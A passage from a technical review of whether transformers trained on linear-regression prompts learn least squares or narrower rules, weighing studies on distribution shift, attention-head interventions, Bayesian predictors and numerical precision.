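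With the mismatch, the model's errors are about three times as large as on ordinary prompts when it has 20 examples and nearly seven times as large when it has 40, while least squares remains exact. Garg and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that the mismatch does not affect the model. With 30 or more variables, the results also varied widely between training runs, although larger networks usually did better.

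### Rivals missing from the list

The transformer beat two alternatives, a form of nearest-neighbour lookup that could hardly work in 20 dimensions and a single step of gradient descent. Ruling these out leaves least squares as a possible explanation, but it also leaves a great many other procedures.

The comparison with nearest-neighbour prediction leaves out lookup with a better measure of similarity. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that kernel smoothing judges similarity only by the distance between inputs, whereas attention can use the outputs to help learn its measure. In a deep network, the early layers might roughly estimate w, and the later layers might then look for examples that are close to the query along that direction. Forty examples are plenty for a search in one dimension. The orthant test's lower limit of 0.5 doesn't apply to this method,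 because the method's shares depend on the outputs.

Any prediction that copies outputs from the prompt, or averages them with positive weights, lies between the lowest and highest outputs in the prompt. With 40 examples, the correct answer falls outside that range in 2 cases out of 41, and those cases alone add roughly 0.016 to the average error of such a prediction. The network's average error over all cases is 0.0006, so its last step cannot be copying or averaging the prompt's outputs in this way, whatever measure of similarity it uses. This argument is much better than the comparison with three neighbours, and it requires only the accuracy that Garg and colleagues already measured.

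Alternative explanations in which the network calculates an answer instead of copying one are harder to exclude. Attention heads can subtract as well as add, so a network can combine the examples' outputs with negative coefficients and predict values outside their range. It might take gradient steps whose sizes depend on the prompt, or use a long formula that training has fitted to normally distributed inputs. It might also copy when the query matches an example and calculate when it doesn't. Garg and colleagues tested queries identical to one of the examples, and with ten examples the error was 0.001, against at least 0.5 for a fresh query. But nearest-neighbour lookup and least squares both give the exact answer in that test, so it can't distinguish them.

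### Similarity matching in language models

Lookup is better suited to text tasks than to regression. When the outputs are labels such as "positive" and "negative", the correct label usually appears among the examples, so a weighted vote can be exactly right.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models take such a vote. They prove that, under a simplified statistical model of text, the ideal prediction approaches kernel smoothing as the number of examples grows. They then averaged the labels in the prompt themselves, using the attention weights of each head in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For film reviews, the best head's average matched 89.2 per cent of the model's answers. But they picked that head from 448, and guessing between two labels would match 50 per cent. On a task about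 whether one sentence follows from another, the best head matched 63 per cent. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted vote ignores the order of the examples, whereas changing the order can considerably change a language model's answers. They also acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why models often do well even with random labels.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, replaced the labels with the meaningless "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to get their meaning from the examples. In GPT-J and Llama-7B they found six heads that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". Disabling the six for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent, which is well below chance, so the models had mostly switched to the opposite label. Disabling the other six raised accuracy to about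 99 per cent. This is what one would expect if, as Yu and Ananiadou suggest, the heads carry votes whose size depends on how well an example matches the query.

Something similar may happen with numbers. In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 200 random numbers and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the next one. A smoother that places a small bump of probability on each earlier number reproduced much of LLaMA-2's behaviour with only two adjustable parameters, the bumps' width and shape. The textbook version, with a preset width and shape, fitted less well.

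The strongest reply concerns induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task in a compact form that can make a model perform it without examples. Across 12 language models, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy on ten-example prompts much more than disabling induction heads did. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. These results conflict with those of Olsson and colleagues partly because the earlier study defined in-context learning differently, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest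 models.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened during training instead. They trained a billion-parameter language model but ignored its errors wherever it could have found the next token by copying from an earlier repetition, which applied to 31.7 per cent of the tokens. This model was much worse at repeating random sequences. They then tested it on 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". When they kept the correct answer out of the examples, its average score was 22.1 per cent, against 15.1 per cent for a normally trained model.

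Copying still mattered when the correct answer could appear among the examples. On three tasks of this kind that involve whole sentences, the normal model scored 39.2 per cent and the one discouraged from copying scored 9.4. Han and colleagues and Yu and Ananiadou found their evidence for voting under these conditions, so both sides may be right about different tasks. But if the answers in the examples are Athens and Beijing, voting among them cannot produce Cairo. The model must already have that fact in its weights, and the examples may only indicate that the task is to name capitals.

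## Which changes in the test data does the model survive, and which break it?

The last step in the case for a general method is that the network keeps working when the test data change. Least squares is a demanding standard because, given enough noiseless examples to determine the function, it is exact for inputs of any size or direction and for any weight vector. Garg and colleagues froze their network after pretraining and tested it on eight changes to the data, including the orthant test, and later researchers tried harsher changes.

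Test data can differ from pretraining data in the tasks, including any noise in their outputs (task shift), in the inputs of the whole prompt (input shift), or only in the relation between the query and the examples (query shift). It also matters whether the new data lie within the range that pretraining covered. In 20 dimensions, 99 per cent of standard normal inputs have a length between 2.7 and 6.3, although any length is possible. Doubling every input gives a typical length of about 9, and only about one pretraining input in 250 million is that long. Inputs of ordinary length stay within range whatever their direction, because pretraining covered all directions equally.

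### Unusual inputs of ordinary length

In one test, Garg and colleagues drew all the inputs of a prompt, including the query, from a random 10-dimensional subspace, and scaled them so that their average squared length matched pretraining. Ten examples are then enough to determine the answer. The network's error was 0.036 after 10 examples, 0.0014 after 20 and 0.00057 after 40, which is as low as on ordinary prompts.

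The low error is impressive because between 10 and 20 examples the inputs are linearly dependent, meaning that some are combinations of others, which practically never happens in an ordinary prompt that short. Garg and colleagues take it as a sign of "a valid orthogonalization procedure", which removes from each new example whatever the earlier ones already account for. With 40 examples, the single gradient step that works best on ordinary prompts would have an error of about 0.57 here, a thousand times the network's.

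The network did see some low-dimensional inputs during training, because the warm-up schedule set some of the input coordinates to zero for the first 30,000 of its 500,000 steps. This probably doesn't explain the result. Those inputs always lay along the same few coordinates instead of in random directions, and Garg and colleagues found little difference in most tests when they trained without the schedule.

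A harsher test kept all 20 directions but made their variances very unequal, in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/400. The network matched least squares for the first ten examples. After that its error levelled off, while the error of least squares kept falling and reached zero at 20 examples. The ten strongest directions carry 97 per cent of the variance in this test, so the network recovers the part of the function that most affects the output and misses the small remainder. Its error was still less than half that of nearest-neighbour prediction in most cases.

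The network also did well when the examples carried no information about the answer. Garg and colleagues tested this by choosing queries at right angles to every example input. The best response is then zero, which gives an average error of 1, and the network's error was close to 1.

### Noisy outputs

Pretraining contained no noise, but Garg and colleagues also tested the network on outputs with added noise of variance 1. Its error followed that of least squares, including a pattern known as double descent. As examples accumulate, the error falls, climbs steeply as the number of examples approaches the number of variables, which is 20 here, and then falls again. Near 20 examples, least squares has just enough weights to fit the noise exactly, and doing so often makes those weights very large. The expected error of least squares is about 0.56 with 10 examples, infinite with 20 and 0.05 with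 40. Ridge regression with the right penalty would have an error of about 0.2 with 20 examples.

The network shares a flaw of least squares even though a better method exists, which suggests that it runs least squares. The evidence is stronger for prompts with more than 20 examples. With up to 20, some weight vector fits any list of outputs exactly, so a noisy prompt is indistinguishable from a noiseless prompt with a different weight vector, and the least-squares answer is the one that pretraining rewarded. Beyond 20, noise creates prompts unlike those in pretraining, because no linear function fits all the outputs. Garg and colleagues report that the network tracks least squares closely there too, except near the peak.

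### Prompts of the wrong size

Multiplying every weight vector by 3 changes the outputs in the same way as multiplying every input by 3, because (3w)·x = w·(3x). Garg and colleagues tested both kinds of scaling, by 3 and by three other factors, with 40 examples. Their definition of the error divides by the number of variables but does not adjust for the size of the outputs. If they used it here, always answering zero would give the errors in the second column.

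| Factor | Always answering zero | Network, weights scaled | Network, inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Scaling the weights does the model little harm, though its predictions don't scale exactly as those of least squares do. With least squares, tripling the outputs triples the prediction. A network that followed this rule would have an error of 0.0054 when the weights triple (nine times 0.0006), but the measured error is five times that.

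Scaling the inputs hurts the model's accuracy far more than the other change does. The outputs are identical in the two tests, so unfamiliar outputs cannot explain the difference. When the inputs are a third of their usual size, the model may even do worse than a program that always answers zero.

Larger networks cope better with some of these changes. Garg and colleagues compared networks of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems with 10 to 50 variables. On the orthant test and on inputs with unequal variances, the error usually dropped considerably with size, even where the gain on ordinary prompts was small. With noisy outputs, the network with 1.2 million parameters already almost matched least squares. On scaled inputs, the error showed no clear trend with size, and it differed greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting point, even with 10 variables.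 Inputs of these sizes practically never occur in pretraining, so it doesn't favour any particular behaviour on them, and the behaviour seems to depend on the random starting point.

### What a single layer stores

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out exactly what training produces in a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which omits the exponential. The pretraining inputs are normally distributed with covariance matrix Λ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The weight vectors are standard normal, and every pretraining prompt contains N examples.

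The training problem is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that it doesn't, given unlimited prompts, infinitely small steps and a suitable starting point. It reaches the best solution this network allows, which for a test prompt with M examples predicts

ŷ = x_queryᵀ · Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I

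where tr Λ is the sum of the coordinates' variances. The network computes the last factor, the average of the yᵢxᵢ, from the prompt. The matrix Γ⁻¹ is part of the weights and stays the same for every prompt. Given enough examples, least squares has the same form but a different matrix in the middle:

ŷ = x_queryᵀ · [ (1/M) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ ]⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Least squares corrects for the spread of the inputs in the prompt, while the network corrects for the spread of the inputs in pretraining. The two corrections are nearly the same on long prompts whose inputs are distributed as in pretraining, because the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ approaches Λ, and so does Γ when N is large.

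When the pretraining coordinates are independent and have variance 1, Γ⁻¹ just multiplies by N/(N + d + 1). If M equals N, this rule also comes from one gradient step of the best size and from kernel regression on stored prompts. The shrinkage depends on the length of the pretraining prompts, so longer test prompts don't remove it. With 20 variables and pretraining prompts of 40 examples, the network's error would never fall below about 0.12, however long the test prompt.

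The formula makes it easy to predict which shifts do harm:

- **Task shift.** The weight vector can be anything, since the formula contains no stored information about w. Noise in the outputs averages out over a long prompt. If the outputs come from a curved function, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit.
- **Query shift.** The query appears only as a factor at the front, so an unusual query does no harm if the example inputs are ordinary and numerous.
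- **Input shift.** The stored matrix no longer matches the spread of the inputs in the prompt, and the prediction is wrong however many examples there are.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, both with variance 1 in pretraining, and all prompts are long. The true weight vector is (1, 1), but in the test prompt the first coordinate has variance 4. The average of the yᵢxᵢ then approaches (4, 1), and the stored matrix barely changes it because the matrix is close to the identity. For the query (1, 0), the network outputs about 4 instead of 1. Least squares divides the first entry by 4 and gives the correct answer. If instead every input in a pretraining-style prompt is tripled, including the query, the network's output is nine times too large.

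Zhang and colleagues see the same failure in Garg and colleagues' results on scaled inputs. They are right about the kind of change that causes trouble, but the size of the failure is very different. An answer nine times too large has a squared error 64 times that of always answering zero, whereas the 12-layer network does better than always answering zero on tripled inputs, whichever way Garg and colleagues scaled the error.

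### Several layers

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* extends the theorem to deeper models, with a formula for the error under a changed input covariance. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) considers a simplified model with L layers, pretrained on one input distribution. In the simplest case, each direction keeps its identity and only its variance changes, to r times the pretraining value. The formula then reduces to

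error / error of always answering zero = (1 − r)^(2L)

If r is 1/2, twelve layers practically eliminate the error. If r is 2, the ratio is 1 at every depth, so extra layers don't help. Doubling the inputs makes r equal to 4, and each layer then multiplies the squared error by nine.

In the subspace test of Garg and colleagues, the input variance doubles in ten directions and vanishes in the other ten, so the simplified model would do no better than always answering zero. But their real network had an error of 0.00057. On doubled inputs, twelve simplified layers would be wrong by a factor of hundreds of billions, but the real network's error was 0.043. As on the orthant test, the real network must be adjusting to the inputs in the prompt, though not fully.

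Zhang and colleagues found similar results in larger networks. They pretrained GPT-2-style networks on 20-variable problems, with prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, and tested them on inputs whose variances changed randomly from prompt to prompt. Networks pretrained on inputs with equal variances still did well when the random variances averaged 1, but failed when the average was 4 or 9.

The error also rose abruptly once a test prompt had more examples than the pretraining prompts, even when nothing else changed. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the position encodings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the sequence. If pretraining never uses place 90, the vector for that place keeps its random starting values.

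### A ceiling on the outputs

The theorem allows the weight vectors to be arbitrarily large. Standard transformers tolerate a narrower range, as Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) found in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, using linear functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b. They trained more than 30 small transformers with 1 to 18 layers. The main group was pretrained with a, b and x all drawn from a standard normal distribution. At test time, the researchers kept the distribution of x the same and raised the standard deviation of a and b from 1 to 10. Two noiseless examples are enough to determine such a function, so they left the first two predictions out of the average.

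| Standard deviation of a and b | Always answering zero | 1 layer, 1 head | 12 layers, 8 heads | Three nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 52.2 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 199.3 | 153.2 | 73.5 | 4.0 |

The table reports unnormalised squared errors, so they should be compared with the column for always answering zero. The 12-layer network's error is under 2 per cent of that baseline at a standard deviation of 3 and 37 per cent at 10. An 18-layer network did only slightly better, with a squared error of 64.6 at 10. Least squares has no error in any row.

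With only one variable, nearest-neighbour prediction is far better than the network once the functions are steep. It copies the output of the nearest example, so making the outputs ten times as large makes its predictions exactly ten times as large.

Naim and colleagues trace the failures to what they call boundary values, limits that the predictions never exceed. For f(x) = 10x, the 12-layer network's answers stayed between about −13.7 and 13.7, and a 6-layer network's between about −12 and 12. To find out where the limits come from, they pretrained networks with a, b and x spread evenly between −5 and 5, so that no output in training could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On f(x) = 9x, the largest of these networks was accurate up to about 30 and then gave roughly the same answer for larger values. When the outputs in the prompt were far beyond these limits, the predictions became erratic.

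They suggest that the network memorises the largest and smallest values from pretraining. That may be right, but the GPT-2 design limits the size of predictions anyway, because it rescales the final vector to a standard size before turning it into a number. Pretraining then determines the limit.

Naim and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues because the two concern different networks, although Naim and colleagues present theirs as contradicting the claim that task shift is harmless. In the one-layer formula, the prediction is proportional to the outputs in the prompt, so it has no ceiling. The exponential and the rescaling in a standard transformer break that proportionality. The results also fit those of Garg and colleagues, who stopped at a factor of 3, where the one-variable networks were still fairly accurate too.

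Naim and colleagues propose that the networks interpolate between stored sequences similar to the prompt, but they haven't shown that this happens inside the networks. They don't think the networks simply memorised their training data, since each parameter of the largest ones would have had to encode sequences for more than 100 functions.

### Directions missing from pretraining

Size is only one way to leave the pretraining range. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, left out directions instead. They trained the same kind of network as Garg and colleagues, but restricted the pretraining inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace A of the 20-dimensional space. The weight vectors were unrestricted. They then tested the network on new functions with three kinds of input:

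1. Inputs from A, as in pretraining.
2. Inputs from B, the ten dimensions at right angles to A.
3. Inputs from the full space.

Least squares handles all three, needing 10 examples for A or B and 20 for the full space. The network did well on A but badly on B and the full space. Training two or three times as long made no noticeable difference. When Hill and colleagues mixed inputs from A and B, the error rose gradually as the share from B grew.

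The unfamiliar part of each input, which lies outside A, evidently disturbs the network's calculation. Hill and colleagues computed the errors that would result from performing least squares on the part in A and ignoring the rest, and the network's errors were different. This is less surprising given that, after the warm-up, training gives the first layer no signal about how to handle directions in B.

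Another version of the experiment restricted the weight vectors instead, so that the inputs covered the full space but every pretraining task lay in A. The network again did well on tasks from A and badly on tasks from B. This version is in some ways more revealing, because each test input on its own is familiar. Restricting the tasks to 5 or 15 dimensions gave similar failures. On familiar tasks, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace, which is the number of unknown coefficients left to determine.

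Training on restricted tasks favours a method that is better than ordinary least squares on A but useless elsewhere. If all training tasks lie in A, the best method discards the part of each input outside A and fits the remaining ten coefficients, so it needs 10 examples where ordinary least squares needs 20. On a task from B, the same method would fit ten coefficients to what is effectively noise. With 40 examples, its error would be about 1.34 times the error from always answering zero. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between specialisation and robustness in linear transformers, with a sharp transition that depends on the structure of the tasks.

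Hill and colleagues also fitted a linear function to their task-restricted network's predictions, to estimate the weight vector it was implicitly using. The estimated vectors had an average length of 0.35 inside A and 0.04 outside it, so the network's answers hardly depended on the other ten dimensions. But a weight vector drawn from A typically has a length of about 3, and the paper doesn't explain why the estimated ones are so short.

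Hill and colleagues suggest that the network of Garg and colleagues looked much more robust because the test it passed involved a milder shift, between the examples and the query within a prompt rather than between pretraining and test. That describes the orthant test well, since pretraining covered every orthant.

The model passes the subspace test even though all the inputs differ from those of a typical pretraining prompt. The direction of the change explains this success better than whether the inputs differ. Garg and colleagues trained on inputs from the full space and tested on part of it, while Hill and colleagues trained on part of the space and tested on all of it. The second test is harder, so a network can pass the first and fail the second without contradiction.

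### The gap on familiar prompts

When the test data had the same distribution as the training data, Hill and colleagues found that least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the network's once given more than 20 examples. They take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar data.

The gap is real, but only the computer's rounding limits the accuracy of least squares on noiseless data, so any method that stops at an error of 0.0006 looks far worse. Ridge regression, which is certainly a learning algorithm, also fell orders of magnitude short in the same experiment. The comparison therefore rules out an exact least-squares calculation but not an approximate one. The failures on B are much stronger evidence, because a slightly inaccurate approximation would not break down there.

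### A warning sign inside the network

To see how the network handles unfamiliar prompts, Hill and colleagues examined its residual stream. This is the vector at each position that every layer adds its results to. They collected the final vectors, just before the network turns them into predictions, and calculated the directions in which these vectors vary most within each prompt.

For familiar prompts, two directions dominated the variation, and they were almost identical from one prompt to the next. Hill and colleagues call this a spectral signature. For unfamiliar prompts, the variation spread over more directions, and the main ones changed from prompt to prompt.

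They then used the signature to test whether a prompt was familiar. For each prompt, they measured how closely its two main directions matched the usual pair, and they fitted a region that should contain 95 per cent of familiar prompts. Of the new prompts, 94 per cent of those with inputs from A fell inside the region, compared with 19 per cent of those with inputs from B. For a network pretrained on the full space, the figures were 91 per cent for A and 93 per cent for B, which would be expected if the signature depends on pretraining and not on some peculiarity of B. Prompts with a closer match also tended to have a lower error.

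This signature could be a useful warning sign, since checking for it requires no knowledge of the right answers, but it is a weak explanation of the model's failures. The last step only has to turn each vector into a single number, so a working network would naturally use few directions there, and the disorder on unfamiliar prompts could result from failures at earlier steps. Hill and colleagues leave open how the signature arises in training and which parts of the network produce it.

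*The Illusion of Replacement* describes the signature as consistent with memorisation rather than running an algorithm. That goes too far if it means that the network memorised tasks, because the weight vectors in the tests on A were also new, and the network learned those functions from the examples.

### Pretraining on a wider range

Filling gaps in the pretraining data mostly helps, as we would expect if those gaps cause the failures. Hill and colleagues scaled the test inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10 and found that a network pretrained at a single scale quickly became inaccurate. A network pretrained on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size degraded much less. The effect of noise also depends on pretraining. A network pretrained on noisy outputs and tested on clean ones performed about as well as ridge regression, and worse than a network pretrained on clean data.

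Varied pretraining prompts don't help if the network has no way to use the variety. Zhang and colleagues extended their theorem to pretraining prompts with different input variances, each drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The one-layer network still stores only one matrix, which must now be a compromise across all prompts. With very long prompts, the best compromise multiplies the averaging estimator by 1/3. A coordinate with variance λ then contributes λ/3 times the correct amount, which is right only when λ is 3. However many examples the prompt contains, the average error is a third of what it would be if the network always answered zero.

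Their GPT-2-style networks benefited more from the same variety. Those pretrained on random variances handled larger inputs better than those pretrained on equal variances, but they still did worse than least squares when the average variance was 9. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* also rotates the input covariance at random for each prompt, to push the model towards a method that isn't tuned to any one covariance.

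Pretraining on a wider range of values can also reduce accuracy. Naim and colleagues found that networks pretrained on data with a standard deviation of 10 handled large values much better than those pretrained on data with a standard deviation of 1, but were less precise on small values. They conclude that these models must lack either generality or precision. A network of fixed size may well have this trade-off, although least squares does not.

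Models seem to handle shifts much more easily when only the frequency of familiar kinds of task changes. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) pretrains on functions of varying smoothness, where smoother functions are easier to learn, and then tests on one level of smoothness at a time. The errors with and without a further shift in the test tasks are close.

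Changing the architecture may also help. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) tests a modified transformer on linear functions of 10 variables under four kinds of shift, including queries with three times the usual standard deviation. The modified model consistently outperforms a standard transformer of similar size, so at least some of the fragility comes from the standard design rather than from in-context learning itself.

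## Do these failures mean that no learning algorithm was learned?

A sceptic can argue that the network doesn't run least squares, because least squares is right for any inputs when given enough noiseless examples, and the network failed on some inputs in these tests.

That inference is valid, and it rules out more than least squares. Suppose we rotate every input in a prompt, including the query, and leave the outputs unchanged. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all give the same prediction as before, because they use the inputs only through their dot products with one another. The prediction of the network that Hill and colleagues pretrained on half of the space can change, because a rotation can move a prompt from the half it was trained on to the other half. They conclude that least squares, gradient descent and "other similar regression rules" cannot explain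 how such networks generalise. This is right if "similar" means rules that treat all directions alike.

A network can fail on some inputs and still be running a learning procedure, because some learning procedures, including gradient descent, do not work on every input. With one variable, one example and a step size of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the estimated slope by 1 − ηx², where x is the input. If η is 0.5 and x is 1, each step halves the error. If x is 3, the factor is −3.5, and after ten steps the error is about 276,000 times its starting size. Someone who saw only the second case could wrongly conclude that no learning algorithm was running.

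### Two Bayesian predictors

Pretraining rewards a low average squared error. For any given prompt, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average over all possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the examples. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

p(w | examples) ∝ p(w) · exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The first factor, the prior, measures how common the weight vector w is in pretraining. The second measures how well w fits the examples when the outputs contain normally distributed noise of variance σ².

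If pretraining uses M equally common weight vectors, the prior is 1/M for each of them and zero for any other vector. The average then includes only these M vectors, which gives the task-recall formula of Raventós and colleagues.

If pretraining draws its weight vectors from a standard normal distribution, the prior is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2). Multiplying the two factors adds their exponents:

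−[ Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²‖w‖² ] / 2σ²

This is quadratic in w, so the resulting distribution is also normal, and its mean is at its peak, where the square bracket is smallest. Ridge regression minimises the same bracket when its penalty λ equals σ², so the Bayesian average and ridge regression are then the same predictor.

Even with one variable, the estimate based on stored tasks can differ widely from ridge regression. Suppose the stored tasks are the slopes −1 and +1, the noise variance is 0.25 (the value Raventós and colleagues normally use), and the prompt contains a single example with input 1 and output 0.5. The slope +1 has an error of 0.5 and gets a weight of exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The slope −1 has an error of 1.5 and gets a weight of exp(−4.5) = 0.011. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the estimated slope is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5 / (1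 + 0.25) = 0.4.

The table adds a third kind of pretraining, in which every slope between −1 and 1 is equally common. All inputs are 1.

| Slopes in pretraining | 1 example, output 0.5 | 100 examples, output 0.5 | 100 examples, output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only −1 and +1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All between −1 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.99 |

The predictor in the middle row is a specialised learner that predicts very badly when the slope is 3, but under the sceptic's stronger argument it would not count as a learner at all.

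"The network has learned the pretraining distribution" and "the network runs a standard algorithm" can describe the same computation. When the pretraining tasks are normally distributed, a network that has learned their distribution perfectly will compute ridge regression, or minimum-norm least squares if there is no noise. Both descriptions predict the same answers on familiar data, so success there cannot show which is better. Only pretraining distributions for which they predict different answers, such as a finite list of tasks, can give evidence either way. In those cases, transformers sometimes give the answers expected from learning the list and sometimes those of ridge regression.

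### Does the encoding fail, or the procedure?

A defender of the least-squares account could reply that the network fails on unseen input directions because it never learned to encode them, and that it might still contain a good least-squares routine. A transformer first multiplies each input x by an embedding matrix E, which turns the 20 numbers into a longer vector (256 numbers in the networks of Hill and colleagues). The gradient that adjusts E is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at that position. For a direction b at right angles to every pretraining input, each term contributes δ(x·b) = 0, so the inputs never train the network to encode b. At test time, E encodes the unseen part of an input with values largely left over from random initialization, and the later layers can't use the result.

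The details mostly support the premise. Outputs enter through the first column of the same matrix, so training does adjust that column, but it does so to encode outputs. The optimiser also rescales each weight's update separately, which lets the other entries drift, but nothing pushes them towards a useful value. Hill and colleagues tried a small weight decay, which pulls all weights steadily towards zero and could in principle clear the unused part of E, and noticed no appreciable change. At their settings, it would shrink an unused weight by about 0.005 per cent over all of training, so that result is hardly relevant to the reply.

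One test is to freeze everything except the embedding, retrain the embedding on inputs from the full space, and see whether the network recovers its accuracy. The later layers would have to find 20 unknown coefficients, when pretraining never required more than ten. If a new embedding alone restored accuracy, the later layers would have to contain something more general than pretraining required. Retraining the embedding on inputs from only the unseen half B would prove nothing, because the new embedding could rotate B onto the familiar half A. Any network that worked on A would then work on B, even one that had memorised its answers.

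The reply may well hold for the failure on restricted inputs, but it doesn't apply to the matching failure on restricted tasks. In that experiment the inputs covered all 20 dimensions, so every column of E received a signal. The outputs were not unusual either, because w·x has the same spread whether w comes from A or B. Only the relation between inputs and outputs was new, and Hill and colleagues point out that the network never receives the weight vector itself.

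With restricted tasks, the training data do show that the B directions have no effect on the outputs. A network that learns this will discard those directions, possibly in the embedding itself. The fault might then be in the same matrix as it was with restricted inputs, but for a different reason. The network had no chance to learn how to encode B when the inputs were restricted, whereas here it learned something that was true throughout pretraining but false in the test.

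This is how a Bayesian predictor with a narrow prior should behave. On tasks from B, the best method for tasks in A has about 1.34 times the error of always answering zero when given 40 examples. For a weight vector at an angle θ to A, the factor becomes 1.34 · sin²θ, or about a third at 30 degrees. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for linear attention, where even the optimal model's error depends on the angle between the test tasks and the pretraining tasks, and experiments with GPT-2 support it. This looks more like a limitation of the pretraining tasks than a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, as the paper calls it, since a model can be optimal for a narrow set of tasks without doing well on others. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) varies only the weight vectors, drawing them from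 one subspace or from a union of two, and the resulting models generalise differently to tasks in the region between.

### How precisely do transformers solve least squares?

Sceptics can also point to transformers' limited precision on familiar prompts. A numerical algorithm such as gradient descent can keep reducing its error until the computer's rounding stops it. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (2024), Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of transformers stalls near 10⁻⁵ even when the examples fully determine the answer, while gradient descent's error was nine orders of magnitude lower.

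The exact figure depends on the setup. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 5 variables and 20 examples. If each layer performed a step of an iterative method, adding layers should have steadily increased precision. At first the error fell even faster than that of gradient descent, but going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. The deepest networks reached an error of about 10⁻⁸, a million times larger than the minimum 32-bit arithmetic allows.

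Liu and colleagues trace the problem to multiplication. They broke gradient descent down into moving numbers between positions, taking weighted sums, and multiplying pairs of numbers, then trained small transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to move numbers and take weighted sums with errors of about 10⁻⁸, but for multiplication, even eight layers only reduced the error to 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues also prove that a single attention head with the usual exponential cannot exactly square a number for all inputs.

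One remedy is to multiply inputs together directly, using an architecture built only from sums and products, such as linear attention or a gated convolution. A gated convolution with weights set by hand carries out gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But when Liu and colleagues trained one on whole least-squares problems in the usual way, it did no better than a transformer. Training estimates each update from a small random batch of problems, and once the remaining error is tiny, the differences between batches outweigh the useful signal. Liu and colleagues therefore lowered the learning rate while the gradients from different batches agreed, raised it when they disagreed, and averaged successive updates.

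With this recipe, three-layer models learned a single step of gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. An ordinary program can then apply the model repeatedly to solve the whole problem, with a final error of about 10⁻¹². The models could also learn up to four steps at once, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. The fix is only partial, because no network in this work learned the complete procedure at such precision.

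The stall, like the gap Hill and colleagues measured on familiar prompts, rules out only an exact calculation. A network running an iterative method with slightly inaccurate products would stall in the same way.

A second result in the 2025 paper is harder to explain away. Liu and colleagues made the weight vectors ten times larger but kept the spread of the inputs the same, so gradient descent with a fixed step size still converged. If an imprecise method's errors were a constant fraction of the answer, its squared error would have grown 100-fold, but the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸.

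Both results would make sense if the network approximates products with a curve fitted to the numbers in its pretraining data. Such a curve would be slightly off within the range of those numbers and badly off beyond it. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why larger outputs reduce accuracy so much when the method itself shouldn't depend on their size.

Training a model to match an algorithm very closely on familiar data doesn't guarantee that it will generalise well either. Liu and colleagues trained a gated convolution and a linear-attention model to imitate the same gradient step, and both did so with accuracy close to the limits of the hardware. On unfamiliar outputs, the transformer lost about 10,000 times as much accuracy as the gated convolution. The linear-attention model did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged when it was applied repeatedly.

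### A patchwork of narrow rules

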